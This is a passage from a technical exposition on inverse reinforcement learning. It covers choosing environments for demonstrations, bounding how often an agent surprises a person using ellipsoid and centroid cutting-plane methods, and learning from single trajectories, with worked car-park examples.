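Their rule for choosing the next environment is greedy, in that it looks only one step ahead. For each environment $E$ on the list, the experimenter considers every policy $\pi$ that the subject might show, given what is still possible, and finds the one that would remove the least volume. It then picks the environment where this worst case is best:

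$$\max_{E}\;\min_{r\in K}\;\min_{\pi\in \mathrm{OPT}(E,r)}\Big[\operatorname{vol}(K)-\operatorname{vol}\big(K\cap K(E,\pi)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathrm{OPT}(E,r)$ is the set of optimal policies and $K(E,\pi)$ is the set of rewards that would explain $\pi$.

Looking one step ahead works well because experiments have diminishing returns. The set $K$ only shrinks, so an experiment can't rule out more rewards later than it would have ruled out earlier. This property is called submodularity. Amin and Singh prove that each greedy step closes at least $1/n$ of the remaining gap to the largest volume that any strategy could guarantee to remove with $n$ experiments. After $B$ steps, at most a fraction $e^{-B/n}$ of the initial gap is left.

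The greedy rule needs at most 47 experiments to be sure of matching what the best strategy achieves in 10, to within 1 per cent of the total volume, since $10\ln 100 \approx 46$. This guarantee isn't tight, but it holds for any list of environments. The experimenter usually can't compute the rule exactly and has to estimate the volumes from random samples.

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on simulated agents with a discount factor of 0.8, using the mazes from the last section, where a single maze left an error of more than 5. In each round the rule sampled 10 mazes and picked one of them, using 1,000 sampled rewards to estimate the volumes. For comparison, they ran two methods that drew mazes at random. One gave every possible wall an even chance of appearing, and the other varied the density of walls from row to row and column to column.

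Over 20 simulations, the largest error in any cell after 25 mazes averaged 0.27 for the greedy rule and 0.97 for the better of the random methods. The greedy rule had reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. The smaller rewards were worth 1, so 0.97 is about the error from missing one completely, while an error of 0.27 is small enough to distinguish them from empty cells. The random methods seemed to have stopped improving, perhaps because nothing more could be learned from typical random mazes.

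The volume of the set of possible rewards is only a rough measure of how much an agent still needs to learn. If demonstrations have determined 99 of the reward's 100 entries almost exactly, the volume is tiny, but the last entry could still be anywhere between −1 and 1. If that entry represents the person's concern about pedestrians, the agent doesn't yet know enough to drive safely.

### Looking for the environment where the agent would do worst

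A different measure is how much the agent's ignorance would cost. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent keep a probability distribution over possible rewards and look for the environment in which it expects to do worst:

$$\max_{E}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[V^*_{E}(r)-V^{\pi}_{E}(r)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the loss from following $\pi$ instead of the best policy for the reward $r$. The agent averages this loss over the rewards it considers possible, finds the policy with the smallest average, and asks for a demonstration in the environment where even that policy does badly.

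Suppose the agent thinks space B is equally likely to be better than space A by 0.2 or worse by 0.4. If both spaces are free, its best choice is A, with an expected loss of 0.1. If cones block A, it can only park in B and loses nothing. So it asks for a demonstration with both spaces free. It won't ask for one just to learn a part of the reward that never affects what it should do. If the expected loss falls to zero in every environment on the list, the average of the rewards it still considers possible leads to an optimal policy in all of them.

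In the first test, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always goes to the same goal, so the agent never learns about the other two. When the agent placed the obstacles itself, it found all three goals and most of the lava after two runs in each of three mazes. With random mazes, it didn't find all the goals.

The second set of tests used a maze with continuous movement and three simulated bodies, with different walls, gravity or body shapes in each environment. Every method learned from 50 runs. The table gives the average score in ten environments where the agent had never seen the expert. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

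| Task | Environments chosen by expected loss | Environments chosen at random | One environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

Seeing the expert in several environments was better than seeing it in one, but choosing the environments carefully beat choosing them at random only in the maze and, less clearly, with the swimmer. For the swimmer, copying the expert's actions from one environment scored 130, so learning a reward was unnecessary. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to use an approximation in these tests because the full Bayesian calculation is practical only for small problems. The amount of computation it requires grows with the square of the number of rounds. They also give no bound on how many demonstrations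 the method needs.

### A guarantee for experts who usually choose well

Villin and colleagues give such a bound for an entropy-regularised expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. In each of $n$ rounds, the agent picks an environment from a fixed list and sees $m$ runs there. The goal is to keep its worst loss across the list small.

The method uses the last section's measure of how much a run in each environment would reveal. For a driver who chooses B with probability $p$, the information about the difference in reward between A and B is $p(1-p)/\lambda$. For a reward with many weights, this information is a matrix $M_E$, the second derivative of the best achievable value with respect to the weights. The information that environment $E$ gives about a change in the weights along a direction $v$ is $v^\top M_E v$.

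The agent adds up the matrices of the environments it has already used and scores each candidate for the next round by

$$g_k(E)=\max_{v}\frac{v^\top M_E\,v}{v^\top\,(M_{E_1}+\dots+M_{E_k})\,v},$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions that at least one environment on the list can reveal. Suppose earlier runs have given 10 units of information about the neighbour's car and 0.5 about pedestrians. An environment that offers 2 units about the car and 0.1 about pedestrians scores 0.2. One that offers nothing about the car and 0.4 about pedestrians scores 0.8, so the agent picks it, even though it offers less information in total.

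Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in an environment is at most that environment's score times a factor that is the same for every environment. The agent therefore chooses the environment with the highest score, where the bound on its loss is largest. This is similar to choosing the environment with the greatest expected loss, but it takes less computation because the agent can reuse policies it already computed while estimating the reward.

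This choice is circular, because how much the agent can learn from an environment depends on how the expert behaves there, which depends on the reward the agent is trying to learn. If the agent wrongly thinks that a driver is undecided, it will greatly overrate the value of watching them. Villin and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up in which the agent goes through the list in turn (round-robin). The agent begins to choose only when its estimate is reliable.

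After the warm-up, the worst loss across the list is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions that the list can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related number that also allows for chance in the environments themselves. The result requires the warm-up to take no more than half of the rounds, and it also limits how many runs per round are useful. For an agent that goes round-robin to the end, the analysis gives a similar bound with the length of the list in place of $d_U$. Choosing therefore has a better guarantee only when the list is longer than $d_U$, for instance when it contains many environments that reveal much the same thing.

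### How long the warm-up would have to be

The warm-up ends when the agent has enough information about even the direction it knows least well. The exact condition is

$$\min_{\|v\|=1} v^\top(M_{E_1}+\dots+M_{E_k})\,v \;\ge\; \frac{32\,R^2 d_\star}{(1-e^{-1})^2\,m}\,\log\frac{3\,d_\star nm}{\lambda\delta},\qquad R=\frac{H(H+1)B_\phi}{\lambda},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $B_\phi$ limits the size of the features and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Because $R$ is squared, the requirement grows with the fourth power of the length of a run.

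Villin and colleagues call the condition conservative. With the settings from their own experiments, which had 100 rounds, the warm-up would last more than four million rounds. They used runs of 100 steps, $\lambda = 0.05$, $B_\phi = 1$ and one run per round, which makes $R$ equal to 202,000. Even with the smallest possible $d_\star$, the right-hand side is above $9\times10^{11}$, and each round adds at most 200,000 to the left-hand side.

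So they couldn't follow the theory exactly, and set the warm-up to a third of the rounds. They also ran a version with no warm-up, and it did better, even though the proof needs one. When the environments differed from each other in uneven ways, the loss rose steadily with the length of the warm-up. A warm-up of a third raised it by about 15 per cent, and going round-robin to the end roughly tripled it.

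### What the experiments found

The first experiments used randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions, grouped in lists of ten. Villin and colleagues controlled how well a reward learned in one environment would carry over to the others on its list. When the environments were equivalent, every method, including plain imitation, did about equally well. When they were all moderately different, choosing which environment to use next was hardly better than round-robin.

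Choosing environments helped when some were very similar and others were different. The agent then concentrated on the ones that had most in common with the rest and on the one least like the others. Villin and colleagues tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The worst loss was 0.126 for choosing from the start, 0.136 with the warm-up, 0.165 for the environment-design method, 0.196 for round-robin and 0.244 for learning from a single environment.

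The second experiment used 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid, with three goals of different worth. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 runs to reach the same worst loss that round-robin reached with 100. The claim that active choice needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result, but the guarantee doesn't cover the version without a warm-up. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 runs.

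The theory doesn't predict this saving. The reward had a separate weight for each state and action, giving 245 weights in the mazes and 100 in the random environments. Demonstrations can reveal most of these, so in both experiments $d_U$ was almost certainly larger than the number of environments on the list. That would make the bound for choosing no better than the bound for round-robin. The evidence for active choice is therefore mostly experimental, from small simulated problems where the expert's behavior matched the model exactly.

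The maze results also conflict with Kleine Buening and colleagues' earlier claim that a maze in which the expert can't reach any goal gives no information. About a third of the mazes in the later experiment were of this kind, and the agent often chose them. An entropy-regularised expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that none of the cells it can reach is worth more than the others. The agent does learn from this if the model of the expert is right, but a person in such a maze might stop moving or complain, and the agent would have to interpret that behaviour instead.

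If the agent can't alternate between choosing demonstrations and watching them, it can choose them all in advance, treating the unknown reward as zero when it estimates how much information they would provide. This did nearly as well as choosing round by round in the random environments, but it did worse than round-robin in the mazes.

### One reward for everything

Like the 2016 preprint, both later methods vary only the environment and have no separate task reward. If an agent learned to park this way, its reward estimate would combine the wish to be near the door with the concern about the neighbour. It could use that estimate in a car park with a different layout, but not when the person wants something else, such as to load furniture. To recover the background reward, it would have to know the task reward behind the demonstrations and subtract it from the estimate.

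Known task rewards could also make the demonstrations more informative. The agent learns little from a driver who almost always chooses B, but it could raise the task reward for A until the driver was undecided, when each choice would be most informative. The binary search does the same thing when it puts its threshold in the middle of the range. Villin and colleagues' agent can't do this because it can change only the environment. A combined method might need fewer demonstrations than either, though their guarantee would need a new proof.

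## Counting surprises when tasks come from outside

An agent that takes tasks as they come can't ensure that each demonstration gives it useful information. Even so, Amin, Jiang and Singh proved in Theorem 2 of the NIPS paper that there is a limit to how often it can surprise the person. If the background reward has ten unknown entries and the tolerance is 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 surprises. That is a lot to ask of a person, but choosing the agent's guess differently lowers the limit to about 80.

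### Every task as a choice between vectors

A policy's value is the dot product of the total reward and the policy's occupancy. The transition rules matter only because they determine which occupancies are possible. A task therefore comes down to a list of vectors, one for each policy, from which the person picks the vector $x$ that maximises

$$(\theta^* + R)\cdot x .$$

Amin, Jiang and Singh call this a linear bandit, after a family of problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose value is a dot product. The learner usually finds out how much reward each choice earned. In the NIPS paper's version, the agent finds out only whether its loss exceeded the tolerance and, if so, which vector the person would have picked.

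The list is usually far too long to write out. With 100 states and four actions, there are $4^{100}$ policies, or about $10^{60}$. But the agent doesn't need the full list, because it can find the best vector for a guess $c$ at the background reward by ordinary planning in an MDP with the known reward $c+R$. The limit on surprises depends only on the number $d$ of entries in each vector, not on the length of the list.

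One entry in each vector is redundant, because the background reward is 0 in the reference state and the agent can shift the task reward by a constant to make it 0 there too. Dropping that entry leaves $d = |S| - 1$. In the car park, with the gate as the reference state, parking in A is the vector (1, 0) and parking in B is (0, 1). Looping back once and then parking in B is (0, 0.9), and circling forever is (0, 0).

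The same reduction works if the reward depends on $d$ features of a state, such as whether another car can get out, instead of on the state itself. The background reward then has one weight per feature, and a policy's vector holds the discounted total of each feature. A person with ten concerns has ten weights however many states the car park has, so the limit no longer depends on the number of states.

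Using features raises the limit on surprises somewhat, because the proof needs vectors whose entries, ignoring signs, add up to at most 1. If each feature lies between −1 and 1, the NIPS paper ensures this by dividing the totals by $d$, which also divides every loss by $d$. With ten features, a tolerance of 0.1 in the person's own units becomes 0.01, and the limit rises from about 1,065 surprises to about 1,571.

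### The ellipsoid algorithm

The agent has to act on a guess at $\theta^*$ in every task. A guess near the middle of the remaining possibilities is useful because a surprise then lets the agent rule out a good part of them. But each surprise makes the remaining set more complicated and its middle harder to find, so the algorithm replaces the set with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains it. Shor, Yudin and Nemirovskii developed this idea for optimisation in the 1970s.

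1. Before the first task, the agent finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the prior set $\Theta_0$. If the agent knows only that each entry lies between −1 and 1, this is a ball of radius $\sqrt d$ around 0.
2. A task arrives, with its vectors and its task reward $R$.
3. The agent takes the centre $c$ of the ellipsoid as its guess and picks the vector $x$ with the largest $(c+R)\cdot x$.
4. If the loss is at most $\varepsilon$, the ellipsoid stays as it is.
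5. If the loss is larger, the person shows the best vector, $x^*$. The agent keeps the half of the ellipsoid where $(\theta - c)\cdot(x^* - x)\ge 0$ and replaces it with the smallest ellipsoid that contains this half.

The third step includes $R$, which the printed algorithm leaves out. The proof requires $R$, and the paper's second algorithm, for single trajectories, includes it. An agent that ignored $R$ when acting could mistake a surprise caused by the task reward for evidence about $\theta^*$ and might discard its true value.

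The last step sounds like a hard geometric problem, but it has an exact solution, which the monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) derives. An ellipsoid consists of the points with $(\theta-c)^\top H^{-1}(\theta-c)\le 1$, where the matrix $H$ sets its shape. Writing $v$ for $x^*-x$, the new centre and matrix are

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{d+1}\,\frac{Hv}{\sqrt{v^\top Hv}},\qquad
H' = \frac{d^2}{d^2-1}\left(H-\frac{2}{d+1}\,\frac{Hvv^\top H}{v^\top Hv}\right).$$

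These hold for $d\ge 2$. With a single unknown entry, the agent halves an interval. With ten entries, the agent stores 65 numbers, ten for the centre and 55 for the matrix, regardless of the number of surprises.

### Two surprises in two dimensions

In this example, the background reward has two entries, each between −1 and 1. The possible values fill a square, and the smallest ellipse around it is a circle with centre (0, 0) and radius $\sqrt2$. The true background reward is $\theta^* = (-0.8, 0.4)$, and the tolerance is 0.1.

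In the first task, the agent chooses between two actions with vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the task reward is $R = (0.2, 0)$. The agent's guess is (0, 0), so it values the first action at 0.1 and the second at 0, and takes the first. The person's total reward is $(-0.6, 0.4)$, so the first action is actually worth −0.3 and the second 0.2. The loss is 0.5, so the person is surprised and shows the second action.

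Here $v = (-0.5, 0.5)$, and the agent keeps the half of the circle where $\theta_2 \ge \theta_1$. The smallest ellipse around that half-circle has its centre at (−0.33, 0.33). Its half-width falls from 1.41 to 0.94 along $v$ but grows from 1.41 to 1.63 at right angles to $v$. The area falls by a factor of 0.77.

A cut through the middle would ideally give a factor of 0.5, but the ellipse's factor is larger because the ellipse includes values that the agent has ruled out. For example, it contains the point (0.1, 0), which the agent has ruled out because its first entry is larger than its second. Both ends of the ellipse also lie outside the original circle.

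If the same task comes back, the agent adds $R$ to its new guess and gets (−0.13, 0.33). It now values the actions at −0.07 and 0.17 and takes the second, as the person would.

Suppose the next task has the same two actions but a task reward of (0.9, 0). The agent's total is (0.57, 0.33), so it takes the first action. The person's total is (0.1, 0.4), so the agent loses 0.15 and causes another surprise. The new cut goes through (−0.33, 0.33), and the centre moves to (−0.56, 0.56).

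The agent's estimate of $\theta_2 - \theta_1$ has gone from 0 to 0.67 to 1.11. The true difference is 1.2. An error of 0.09 can cause a loss of at most 0.044 in a choice between these two actions, so the agent can't surprise the person with them again unless a surprise in some other task moves the centre.

### Why the surprises run out

The proof tracks the volume of the ellipsoid rather than the quality of the agent's guess, which can get worse in some respects after a surprise. Each surprise reduces the volume by at least a fixed factor, and the volume can never fall below a certain floor.

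Suppose that the agent picks $x$ and surprises the person, who shows $x^*$. By the definition of a surprise,

$$(\theta^*+R)\cdot(x^*-x) > \varepsilon .$$

The agent picked $x$ because it was best for the guess $c$, so $(c+R)\cdot(x^*-x)\le 0$. Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes the task reward:

$$(\theta^*-c)\cdot(x^*-x) > \varepsilon .$$

The true background reward is therefore always in the half that the agent keeps. It is also some distance from the cut, which gives the floor. Any value $\theta$ that the cut removes has $(\theta-c)\cdot(x^*-x)<0$. (The paper prints $\theta + c$ here, but the sign should be a minus.) Subtracting again gives

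$$\varepsilon < (\theta^*-\theta)\cdot(x^*-x) \le 2\,\max_i|\theta^*_i-\theta_i| .$$

The last step holds because the absolute values of the entries add up to at most 1 for both $x$ and $x^*$, and so to at most 2 for their difference. The agent therefore never discards a value in the prior set that is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true value $\theta^*$ in every entry.

These safe values fill a small cube around $\theta^*$. If $\theta^*$ is in a corner of the prior set, part of that cube lies outside the set, but the part inside still contains a cube of side $\varepsilon/2$, and so a ball of radius $\varepsilon/4$. The ellipsoid's volume can't fall below that ball's. The algorithm starts with a ball of radius $\sqrt d$, so the volume can shrink by a factor of at most $(4\sqrt d/\varepsilon)^d$.

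A standard result about ellipsoids says that each cut multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. If there are $M$ surprises, then $M/(2(d+1))$ can't exceed the logarithm of the total shrinkage, so

$$M \le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the volume can shrink by a factor of about $10^{21}$, but each surprise is guaranteed to shrink it by only 4.4 per cent, which gives the bound of 1,065 surprises. The slightly sharper factor in *Convex Optimization*, $e^{-1/(2d)}$, would lower the bound to 968.

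The bound depends only weakly on the tolerance. When $d=10$, halving $\varepsilon$ adds about 150 surprises to the bound. The number of unknown entries matters much more because the bound grows roughly with its square, reaching about 118,500 with 100 states. A smaller prior set would lower the bound. The bound holds for the worst possible sequence of tasks, but Amin, Jiang and Singh don't show that any sequence makes the ellipsoid algorithm do this badly. Each surprise counts once, however much harm it did.

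### An adversary that keeps the agent guessing

When the agent could choose its tasks, seven demonstrations were enough for an accuracy of 0.01, however many states there were. But when tasks come from outside, part of the algorithm's $d^2$ dependence is unavoidable. Theorem 3 in the NIPS paper shows that, for any algorithm, some background reward and some sequence of tasks cause on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ surprises.

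Amin, Jiang and Singh prove it by letting an adversary use the binary search of the last section against the agent. Suppose $\theta^*$ has ten entries, each drawn at random between −1 and 1. The first ten tasks have no task reward. Task $j$ offers a choice between the zero vector, which is worth 0, and a vector with a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere, which is worth $\theta^*(j)$.

The agent knows nothing about the sign of $\theta^*(j)$, so it picks the worse option half the time. In nine cases out of ten, a wrong choice loses more than 0.1. The agent can therefore expect 4.5 surprises in the first ten tasks, whether it tosses a coin or uses a cleverer rule.

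The agent now knows roughly which entries are positive. In the next ten tasks, the adversary adds a task reward of −0.5 to the positive entries and 0.5 to the negative ones. Each total is again equally likely to be above or below 0, so the agent has to guess again. Each further round of ten tasks halves the range for every entry, until the ranges are so narrow that a wrong guess loses less than $\varepsilon$ in reward.

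The exact count has to allow for mistakes that are too small to surprise the person. When the person shows nothing, the agent can't be certain that it got the sign right. With this correction, the expected number of surprises is at least

$$\frac d4\left\lfloor \log_2\frac{2}{5\varepsilon}\right\rfloor ,$$

which is 5 for $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This is an average over random background rewards, so at least one particular background reward must do as badly.

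These tasks are easy to build as MDPs. The agent starts in the reference state and can either stay there or move to state $j$ and remain in it. Amin, Jiang and Singh show more generally how to build an MDP for any task whose vectors have no negative entries. The lower bound therefore applies to sequences of MDP tasks, even with only two actions per state.

In the earlier search, each demonstration gave the agent evidence about every state at once. The adversary asks about one state at a time, so the agent needs separate evidence about each. This explains one factor of $d$ in the upper bound but not the second. For ten entries, the bounds are still very far apart, at 5 and 1,065.

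### Cutting through the centroid

Most of that gap comes from the ellipsoid. In the two-dimensional example, each surprise ruled out about half of the remaining square, but the area of the ellipse fell by only 23 per cent. With more dimensions, the ellipsoid adds back a larger share of what was ruled out. According to *Convex Optimization*, people almost never use the ellipsoid method in practice because the volume falls by hardly more than the guaranteed amount, even when the problem is easy.

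The alternative is to keep the exact set of values that are still possible and use its centroid, or centre of gravity, as the guess. Grünbaum proved in 1960 that, in any number of dimensions, a straight cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume, about 37 per cent, on each side.

No paper on repeated inverse reinforcement learning seems to state what this does to the number of surprises, but it follows from the proof of Theorem 2 with two changes. The argument that $\theta^*$ and the small cube around it survive every cut needs only a guess $c$ that the agent acted on, so it holds for the centroid too. The volume now starts at $2^d$, that of the full cube, and can't fall below $(\varepsilon/2)^d$, that of the small cube. Each surprise leaves at most $1-1/e$ of the volume. Therefore

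$$M \le \frac{d\ln(4/\varepsilon)}{-\ln(1-1/e)} \approx 2.18\,d\ln\frac4\varepsilon .$$

With ten entries and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 80. The bound is of the same order as the adversary's, $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

| Unknown entries | Tolerance | Adversary can force, on average | Limit with centroid | Limit with ellipsoid |
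|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 16 | 48 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 80 | 1,065 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 12.5 | 131 | 1,571 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 49.5 | 796 | 118,532 |

In the two-dimensional example, the centroids happen to coincide with the centres of the ellipses, so the agent would behave identically in those two tasks. But the area of the possible set falls from 4 to 2 and then to 0.89, which is 22 per cent of the original, while the ellipse still has 59 per cent of its original area.

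*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar method in another field. It studies a navigation service that recommends a route, observes which route the driver takes, and gradually learns how much the driver cares about time, traffic and turns. The choice between vectors is the same, but there is no task reward. The service observes the driver's choice every time, and the aim is to limit the total loss, as in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026).

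Gollapudi and colleagues also take their guess from a centroid, but they first pad the set of possible values with a margin of $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. They need the padding because a choice that was only slightly wrong may produce a cut very close to the true value, and the remaining set can become extremely thin. Repeated inverse reinforcement learning doesn't need the padding because the agent makes a cut only after losing more than the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

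### What the centroid costs

Finding the centroid of a set with many flat faces means averaging over the whole set, which is very hard in high dimensions. *Convex Optimization* describes the method as "basically always intractable" in its exact form, and *Lectures on optimization* (2026) calls it impractical as stated. An agent can estimate the centroid by averaging random points from the set, but the cut will then be slightly off the true centroid.

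Gollapudi and colleagues use a version of Grünbaum's theorem that allows for such a miss. If the cut misses the centroid by a distance $t$, each side still has at least

$$\frac1e-\frac{2t(d+1)}{w}$$

of the volume, where $w$ is the width of the set in the direction of the cut. With ten entries, a miss of 1 per cent of the width lowers the guaranteed share from 37 per cent to 15 per cent. The limit on surprises goes up from 80 to about 230, which is still far below 1,065.

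*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) describes a method in between, which uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid inside the set. It needs about as few cuts as the centroid, but finding that ellipsoid takes more work than the simple formula for the one outside. Another, due to Vaidya, needs on the order of $d\log d$ cuts, and its total computing time grows no faster with $d$ than the ellipsoid method's. But the constants in the proof are so large that for ten entries the ellipsoid method has the better guarantee.

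In ordinary optimisation, each cut takes only a small calculation, so it can make sense to accept more cuts if each can be computed quickly. Here, each cut requires the person to be surprised and then give a full demonstration. Spending a few hours of computing to avoid one cut would usually be worthwhile, especially as the agent has to find a new centroid only after a surprise.

Storage is manageable too. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) points out that the computing time per round in Gollapudi and colleagues' method depends on the total number of rounds. An agent that cuts the set only after a surprise avoids this dependence. With ten entries, the set starts with 20 faces and gains at most 80 more.

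Keeping the exact set would also let the agent use evidence that the ellipsoid algorithm doesn't. A demonstration shows that $x^*$ is at least as good as every vector on the list, but the algorithm uses only the comparison with the vector the agent picked. It also doesn't use the rounds when the person isn't surprised, which show that no other vector was better than the agent's by more than $\varepsilon$.

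Adding all these comparisons unchanged could invalidate the proof, because a cut might pass right beside $\theta^*$ and remove part of the small cube. An extra margin of $\varepsilon$ in each comparison prevents this. Everything the agent discards then still differs from $\theta^*$ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ in some entry, so the limit of 80 holds. The added comparisons don't improve the worst case, because a round without a surprise never rules out the guess the agent acted on. In more typical sequences, though, the agent should learn faster.

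### When rankings are enough

Both limits grow as the tolerance shrinks. For some kinds of task without task rewards, an agent can make only a limited number of wrong choices even if the tolerance is zero. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, proved this for tasks whose options form an M-convex set. One example is choosing any three items from a list of ten. The best choice is the three with the highest weights, so the agent needs only the ranking of the weights, not their sizes.

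The paper's simplest algorithm records which items must rank above which others. Every wrong choice adds at least one new pair to the record, and ten items form only 45 pairs, so the algorithm can make at most 45 wrong choices.

This doesn't carry over to repeated inverse reinforcement learning, because a new task reward can change the ranking, as it does on the wet day in the car park. The task reward makes the scale of $\theta^*$ visible, but it also gives the agent more to get wrong. The adversary in Theorem 3 exploits these changes in ranking. Each of its tasks is a choice between the reference state and one other state. These tasks are M-convex, but the number of surprises the adversary can force still grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0.

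### What the agent knows when surprises stop

After the two surprises in the example above, the agent's guess is (−0.56, 0.56), while the truth is (−0.8, 0.4). The difference between the entries is almost right, but both entries are too high. Further tasks with the same two actions will never correct this error. Suppose a new task offers a choice between the first action, (0.5, 0), and doing nothing, with a task reward of (0.57, 0). The agent thinks acting is very slightly better than doing nothing. The person thinks it is worse by 0.115 and is surprised.

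Proposition 2 in the NIPS paper shows that if no possible task could still cause a surprise, however the agent breaks ties, then every entry of the agent's guess at $\theta^*$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value.

The proof shows that any larger error can lead to a surprise. Suppose entry $j$ of the guess $c$ is off by more than $\varepsilon$. If the task reward is $R=-c$, the agent's total reward is zero, so it is indifferent between all actions. The task offers it two actions, the zero vector and the vector with a 1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. To the person, the first is worth 0 and the second is worth $\theta^*(j)-c(j)$, which differs from 0 by more than $\varepsilon$. The agent may pick the worse of the two, which would be a surprise.

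The condition covers every task that could arise, so a long run of tasks without a surprise doesn't meet it. An agent can bring the condition about only if it has some control over which tasks it faces.

In Theorem 4, the agent chooses the task reward but not the environment. As in the proof, the agent sets $R=-c$ in every round so that all actions look equally good to it. If its guess is far enough off, at least one action will surprise the person, and the surprise improves the guess. Theorem 2 limits the number of surprises, so they eventually stop, and the guess is then close to the truth. How close it is depends on the vectors available in the environment.

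Amin, Jiang and Singh measure this by the "spread" of the vectors. Put the $K$ vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$ and subtract their average from each. The spread is the $d$-th largest singular value of the result, which measures how much the vectors vary in the direction where they vary least. After a number of surprises of order $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$, every entry of the guess is within

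$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\operatorname{spread}(X)}$$

of the truth.

The two actions in the example, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), have a spread of 0. Each action's entries add up to 0.5, so raising both entries of $\theta^*$ by the same amount makes both actions better by the same amount and never affects the choice between them, whatever the task reward. In the extreme case, nothing the agent does makes any difference, so all the vectors are identical and the agent can't learn anything.

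Adding the option of doing nothing, (0, 0), fixes the example. The spread of the three vectors is 0.29, and with a tolerance of 0.1 the theorem guarantees each entry to within 0.35. This bound is cautious, because a direct check of these three vectors shows that an error of more than 0.2 in either entry would still allow a surprise.

The theorem also holds for any subset of the vectors, so the factor $\sqrt{K-1}$ need not grow with the number of policies. The agent can base the calculation on a few vectors that differ as much as possible, and $d+1$ of them can be enough.

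The theorem also assumes that the agent breaks each tie in favour of the worst action, but in practice the agent can't tell which action is worst. It could instead repeat the same task reward and try the actions one after another until one surprises the person. This doesn't increase the number of surprises, but finding each one may take up to $K$ rounds, and the person has to judge the agent's behaviour in every round.

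## Noisy demonstrations, changing contexts and total loss

A passenger sees only one drive and can demonstrate only one in response, so Amin, Jiang and Singh extended their limit on the agent's errors to single trajectories. The limit is still finite, but with ten states and a tolerance of 0.1 it is about 400 million. A simpler learning rule, already used in two related problems, lowers it to about 43,000.

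### Judging one action at a time

The reward from a single drive depends partly on luck, so one bad drive doesn't prove that the policy was bad. In the NIPS paper's trajectory protocol, the person checks individual actions instead. The agent makes an error when it takes an action $a$ in a state $s$ with

$$Q^*(s,a) < V^*(s)-\varepsilon .$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of acting as well as possible from $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ first and then acting as well as possible. Both use the person's full reward. After an error, the person takes over in state $s$ and demonstrates from there.

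There are two reasons against having the person start the task afresh, even though that might seem more natural. Suppose an attendant sends each car at random to one of two levels. On the lower level the best space is worth 0.95 to the person, but the agent picks one worth 0.8. On the upper level the only free space is worth 0.1, and the agent takes it.

The agent errs only on the lower level, so whenever the person catches an error, the agent has collected 0.8. A person who started afresh would collect 0.95 half the time and 0.1 the other half, which averages 0.525. Because of this selection bias, the agent would conclude that its own choice was better than the person's. In addition, half of the person's drives would end on the upper level and show nothing about the space the agent should have taken.

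An error always means that the agent's policy would surprise the person in a task that started in $s$, because the agent would lose more than $\varepsilon$ even if it acted perfectly after taking $a$. Theorem 2, which limits the number of surprises, allows each task to start in any state, so it would apply directly if the person could still show an exact occupancy from $s$.

The converse isn't true, because small losses can build up without any single action being an error. In the original car park, the loss from looping back to the gate once is only 0.03, well within the tolerance of 0.1. An agent that wrongly thinks both spaces are worse than the gate will loop for ever. It loses the full 0.3 because it never parks, even though the person counts no errors.

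In general, a policy without errors can lose up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times the tolerance $\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. To keep the whole policy's loss below 0.1, the person would then have to object to every action that loses more than 0.01.

### Learning from batches of errors

If the agent cut its ellipsoid of possible background rewards after every demonstration, one unlucky trajectory could permanently remove the true $\theta^*$. The trajectory algorithm therefore collects $n$ errors before each cut.

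1. The agent acts on its current guess $c$ plus the task reward.
2. After each error, the person demonstrates for $H$ steps from the state where it happened, and the agent records the observed occupancy $\hat z^*$. The agent also works out its own occupancy $z$ from that state, which it can do exactly because it knows the environment.
3. After $n$ errors, the agent averages the differences $\hat z^*-z$ and cuts the ellipsoid through $c$ as before, using this average in place of $x^*-x$. It then starts another batch.

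A batch can combine errors from different tasks. The agent doesn't change its guess during a batch, so it may make the same error $n$ times and receive a demonstration after each.

With exact, endless demonstrations, the average difference would favour $\theta^*$ over $c$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The proof allows up to $\varepsilon/3$ of this to be lost because the demonstrations stop after $H$ steps, and another $\varepsilon/3$ because of chance. The remaining $\varepsilon/3$ is enough to keep $\theta^*$ and a small cube around it inside the ellipsoid. The first loss is easy to control by choosing

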